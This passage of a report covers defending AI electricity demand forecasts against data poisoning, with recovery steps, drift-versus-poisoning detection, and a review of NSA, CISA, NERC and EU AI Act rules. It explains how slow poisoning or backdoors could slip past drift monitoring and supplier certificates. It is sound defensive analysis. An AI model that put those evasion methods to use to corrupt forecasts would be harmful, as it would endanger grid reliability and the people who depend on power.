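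The older hash function SHA-1 shows how long a replacement can take. *PQC Transition Considerations for Power System Automation in IEC 62351*, which Fries (2025) presented for Siemens, dates the first theoretical attack on SHA-1 to 2005 and a practical one to 2017. NIST will not fully disallow it until after 2030. Fries reports that the transition has begun for IEC 62351. Parts of the standard that borrow common internet protocols can adopt updated versions of them, while parts with their own security design need separate work.

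The new algorithms may also need replacing eventually. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic research left the company "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics of two post-quantum standards, though it found no practical break. According to the joint statement, this research is unrelated to the newly found weaknesses. Operators should therefore buy equipment that lets them replace the algorithms, even if it already uses the new standards.

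A weakened signature algorithm also affects old records. Once anyone can forge a 2026 signature, the signature alone no longer proves a file's origin. It still counts as evidence if the operator verified it in 2026 and entered the file's hash in a log that nobody can rewrite, provided the hash function is still sound.

### Removing a bad batch

Suppose an operator retrains its demand model on the first of each month, using the latest 24 months of records. On 20 September it discovers that a file of corrections imported on 3 June falsely raised a utility's recorded loads for January to April by 5%.

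The signed training records show that the July, August and September models used the file and the 1 June model did not. Without such records, staff would have to reconstruct what the archive contained on each training date. The search should also cover everything else derived from the archive, such as the validation gate's limits, the data-repair program and any backup model.

The operator can return to the June model at once, as Cloudflare did when it restored an earlier file. That model lacks only three months of changes and still uses current weather data. But the file of 3 June is only the first known false one, so staff should check earlier submissions from the same account before they trust the model.

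Meanwhile, the operator can use a simpler or outside forecast. In the MISO test, relying on the better vendor's forecast alone would have raised the typical error from about 1,000 MW to about 1,600 MW. Extra reserve can cover a difference like that for a few days. The fallback must not have been trained on the same false records, or it will make the same mistakes.

Deleting the bad file's data would remove this year's January to April and leave the model with only one winter to learn from. It is better to restore the values that the corrections overwrote, then ask the utility which of its changes were genuine. This requires an archive that keeps old versions. A full copy of two years of hourly readings from 10,000 meters takes about 1.4 GB at eight bytes per reading, so 60 monthly copies would take 84 GB. The copies need to be stored where everyday accounts cannot change them.

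If the true values are lost, a linear regression can still forget the batch exactly:

ŵ = (XᵀX − X_bᵀX_b)⁻¹ (Xᵀy − X_bᵀy_b)

Here X and y are all the inputs and recorded loads, and X_b and y_b are those in the bad batch. In the earlier one-parameter example, 730 records averaged 8,480 MW, and 219 of them were false at 9,600 MW. Removing these gives

(730 × 8,480 − 219 × 9,600) / 511 = 8,000 MW

which is the true demand.

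Neural networks have no such formula, so the operator has to retrain them from scratch. Continuing from the contaminated parameters with clean data is quicker but, as the BadTime tests showed, may leave much of a backdoor in place. Full retraining need not take long, since training all of MISO's local networks one after another would take at most 19 hours.

Before restarting the normal process, staff have to block the false file and the account that sent it. Otherwise the next scheduled retraining could load the false corrections again, just as NATS's software kept receiving the same flight plan.

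### Telling slow poisoning from ordinary change

Drift is ordinary change in the data that a model learns from. Electricity demand rises when a data centre opens or households install heat pumps, and it falls when households install rooftop solar panels. Routine retraining adapts the model to these changes, but also to slow poisoning.

Small shifts take a long time to show up among ordinary errors. If a model's daily error varies with a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* days varies by σ/√n. For a shift of δ to stand out at three times that size, the operator needs

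n = (3σ / δ)² days

If daily errors have a standard deviation of 2%, a shift of 1% takes 36 days to detect and a shift of 0.5% takes 144. Real errors tend to persist from one day to the next, so detection would take longer. A model that retrains every month would learn the shift before the alarm went off.

An operator can keep an old model unchanged as a reference to reveal slow changes in the records. If an attacker raises the recorded demand by 0.5% a month for a year, it ends up about 6% above the old model's forecast. The comparison shows the size of the change but not its cause. In an area with 8,000 MW of demand, a new 480 MW data centre would produce the same 6% difference.

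If real extra demand and falsified data would produce the same load records, no test on those records alone can tell them apart, so the operator needs other evidence. Real extra demand must be met by power stations or imports, and a data centre large enough to explain the change needs a grid connection that the utility will have on file. The shape of the change can also help, since a data centre adds load around the clock and heat pumps add it mostly in cold weather. An attacker could imitate either shape, but would find it much harder to falsify the generation figures and connection records as well.

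Real growth in demand usually follows geography, so signed records of origin can also help the operator spot false growth, which follows the route the data took. If demand appears to rise in every area whose data passes through one company but stays flat in similar areas next door, the operator should check that company's systems first.

Forecasting too little demand is more dangerous than forecasting too much, so the safer response to a suspicious trend depends on its direction. If the operator mistakes a real data centre's demand for poisoning and goes back to last year's model, its forecasts will be 480 MW too low. When the trend is falling, the danger is accepting a false decline. The operator can therefore let the model follow a suspicious rise while staff investigate, but should keep extra reserve before relying on an unexplained fall.

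## What official guidance and law ask of operators

An operator can sign its data, keep old versions of its archive and run an unchanged reference model, but hardly any law requires these measures for a demand forecast. The United States and its allies have published detailed but voluntary advice. The European Union has a law that requires protection against data poisoning, but its officials currently interpret it as excluding demand forecasts.

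### Advice on data

Six security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK wrote NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint sheet for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including infrastructure operators. Its most concrete advice concerns stored data:

- Keep training data in a signed database that adds each change as a new entry and never overwrites the old one.
- Have the person who revises a record sign the revision.
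- Check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.
- Consider requiring outside suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data.

Signed revisions would help most with the false corrections described earlier. With personal signatures, PJM would know who changed which hour, even if the utility never sent the notice that PJM asks for. A supplier's certificate is less useful, because an honest company can only certify what it knows, and a company that had planted a backdoor would sign anyway.

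Much of the sheet deals with data collected from the web, which few load forecasts use, but one of its examples also applies to them. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who edits pages shortly before a copy can get false text into it before other editors notice, and the agencies cite an estimate that such edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia. They recommend holding edits for review before each copy. An operator that retrains on the first of every month has the same weakness, since a false correction sent the evening before would enter the model unexamined. Keeping each correction out of training until staff have had two weeks to review it would remove most of that weakness. The delay would do little harm to a model that learns from two years of records.

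The agencies recommend defending against poisoned records with anomaly detection and filtering before each training run, more clean data, and several models that reach a consensus. Consensus helps only if the models learn from separate records, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's partition method, because models trained on the same false archive will produce the same wrong forecast. The agencies refer readers to the 2023 edition of a taxonomy by NIST, the US standards agency, for definitions of the attacks. They do not discuss attackers who know about a filter and plan around it, although most of the tested defences were weakest against such attackers.

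The advice on drift is the most likely to mislead a forecaster. According to the NSA sheet, gradual change is probably ordinary drift, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. Those odds are reasonable, because drift is common and attacks are rare. But an operator who used them to decide what to investigate would miss an attacker who raises load records by 2% at each retraining, and would suspect an attack when a new data centre starts up within a week. The sheet's own examples of drift include an abrupt change, a supplier switching from miles to kilometres.

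### Advice on people and fallbacks

Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment, such as the controllers that Iranian-affiliated intruders altered in 2026. The guidance also covers models that support operators' decisions, which would include a demand forecast even though it does not control equipment.

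Under official guidance, operators should know where their training data are stored, who can change them and how vendors use them. The preferred design sends data out from the control network to the AI system, so that an intruder in the forecasting service gains no route back into the control network. Contracts should require vendors to disclose the AI in their products, report any sign that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch it off. Operators should test first on equipment built for testing and last on live systems.

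The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop. They want staff trained to check a model's output against other sensors and to keep the manual skills they would need if the model failed. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI and to plan how to bypass the model during an attack.

The advice is sensible but fits forecasts poorly. Dispatchers are unlikely to notice a small shift. A threshold based on accuracy reacts too late, because nobody can score tomorrow's forecast until tomorrow, when the slow-starting power stations are already on or off. If the attacker also controls the load records, measured accuracy may never fall. Disagreement between weather suppliers would be a better trigger because the operator can see it the day before.

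The fallback also needs different data, because a non-AI system that reads the same false temperatures would make much the same mistake.

The agencies include a fictional example in which a company considers using AI to predict generator failures. The company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs and requires the data to be protected and logged, but it sets no limit on how far tampered readings may move the prediction. Operators who copied the example would therefore measure whether the model reduced downtime and costs, but not whether tampering could distort its predictions. The document states that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary", and no agency checks whether anyone follows it.

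### Binding rules on the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its regional partners audit companies for compliance, and violations can bring fines. Two of the standards concern the data discussed here.

CIP-012 requires owners and operators of control centres to protect real-time monitoring and assessment data from disclosure and modification in transit between control centres. It would cover live load readings that a utility's control centre sends to a grid operator's. It does not cover a weather company's feed, because the company has no control centre, or corrections to last winter's loads, because they are not real-time data. TOP-003 lets a grid operator specify the data it needs from other grid companies for its next-day studies, and those companies must supply them. Neither standard provides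 a test of whether a value was true when it was sent, or of how a forecasting model responds to a false one.

NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* responded to a US Department of Energy request that followed an executive order of October 2023. The comments focus on how AI could support grid reliability, and they create no duties.

### Does a demand forecast count under the EU AI Act?

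The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 is the only binding text discussed here that covers both data poisoning and feed tampering.

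The main duties fall on the provider, generally the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. A grid operator that builds its own model would be a provider. Before using the system, the provider must assess it or have an outside body do so, declare that it complies, and register it, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

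An AI system for electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or digital infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) reads this narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. The Commission gives examples:

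| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of energy demand, used to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, supervised by a person | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
| Early warning of outages, sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several |
| Monitoring of grid networks for intruders | No | Solely for cybersecurity |
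| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns | Yes | Monitors critical functions |
| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |

The sewage example shows that a forecast can be a safety component. The imbalance example is harder to defend, because the Commission accepts that a fault there could mislead the operator and the market, affect grid stability and cause problems with the electricity supply, yet finds no direct link to harm.

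There is a legal argument, however, that demand forecasts are safety components under the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that a system qualifies if it is meant to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Under the second test, the Commission counts software that only tunes a household gas burner for efficiency as a safety component, because a failure could cause a fire or fill a home with carbon monoxide. A failed demand forecast can lead to a blackout, which endangers people who depend on medical equipment or electric heating.

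However, reserves, dispatchers and fast-starting stations can prevent a false forecast from causing a blackout, whereas a household has no comparable protection from a bad burner. The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The Commission's answer is therefore reasonable for a day-ahead forecast at a large operator that can correct its plan during the day. It is much less convincing for a forecast that guides the restoration of power after a blackout. In the simulation by Chao, Ma and Zhang, a gap of less than 1% between planned and real load stopped the restoration of one microgrid.

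Under the draft, a program that looks for anomalies in grid data could have to meet all the requirements of Article 15, while the forecast it protects would not have to meet any. The boundary is unclear, because the Commission lists another anomaly detector, whose findings a human operator checks, as not high-risk. The guidelines are neither final nor binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

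### Later deadlines and missing standards

Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use on the December date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Systems used by public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installed an anomaly detector in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15. Routine retraining would probably not end the exemption, because it changes the system's parameters, not its design.

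The delay arose partly because the technical standards that would spell out the Act's requirements were unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft when Data Protection Report described it in May. Until it is finished, providers have to decide for themselves what counts as an "appropriate" defence against poisoning.

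### Voluntary advice or binding tests

Official demands match some of the attacks in the research much better than others.

| Attack | Closest official demand | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a weather feed by up to 4 °F | Hashes and signatures on the data | Stops tampering on the connection, but not by someone inside the supplier |
| Someone raises many load records by 25% or more | Anomaly detection before training | Should catch most of it |
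| Someone raises load records by 2% at each retraining | Monitoring for drift | Staff would probably take it for growth in demand |
| A training company plants a backdoor | Certificate from the supplier | The company signs a false certificate |

The agencies chose to make both guidance documents voluntary. CISA and its partners note that technical standards for AI are changing quickly, that most of them suit office computing better than industrial equipment, and that each sector has its own safety procedures. A fixed rule could soon be out of date, or could push operators towards defences that work only against the attacks it names, a limitation that several of the robust training methods had. Europe's missed deadlines also support the case for voluntary advice, since legislators there adopted a duty years before anyone had agreed how to test for it.

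EU legislators chose binding rules for high-risk systems, reasoning that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt society. NERC's standards rest on a similar idea, that a fault at one company can spread to its neighbours. The argument for binding rules is strong for data suppliers because a weather company bears little of the cost of a blackout, and so has little reason to sign its forecasts unless a customer or the law requires it to.

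The research supports requiring operators to test robustness and report the result, but it does not yet support a pass mark, because results vary so much with the model, the data and the attacker's knowledge. An auditor could change the temperatures in a copy of the forecasting system by a fixed amount in the most harmful direction and record how many megawatts the forecast moves. In the Swiss experiment, calculating such changes took under a second on a laptop. The auditor could also ask the operator to restore last year's load records from its archive.

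Operators can get some of these protections without a law requiring them. The European Commission notes that organisations may choose to buy AI systems that meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, even if a member state has not designated those organisations as critical. A grid company could also require signed weather data and a tampering test in its supplier contracts.
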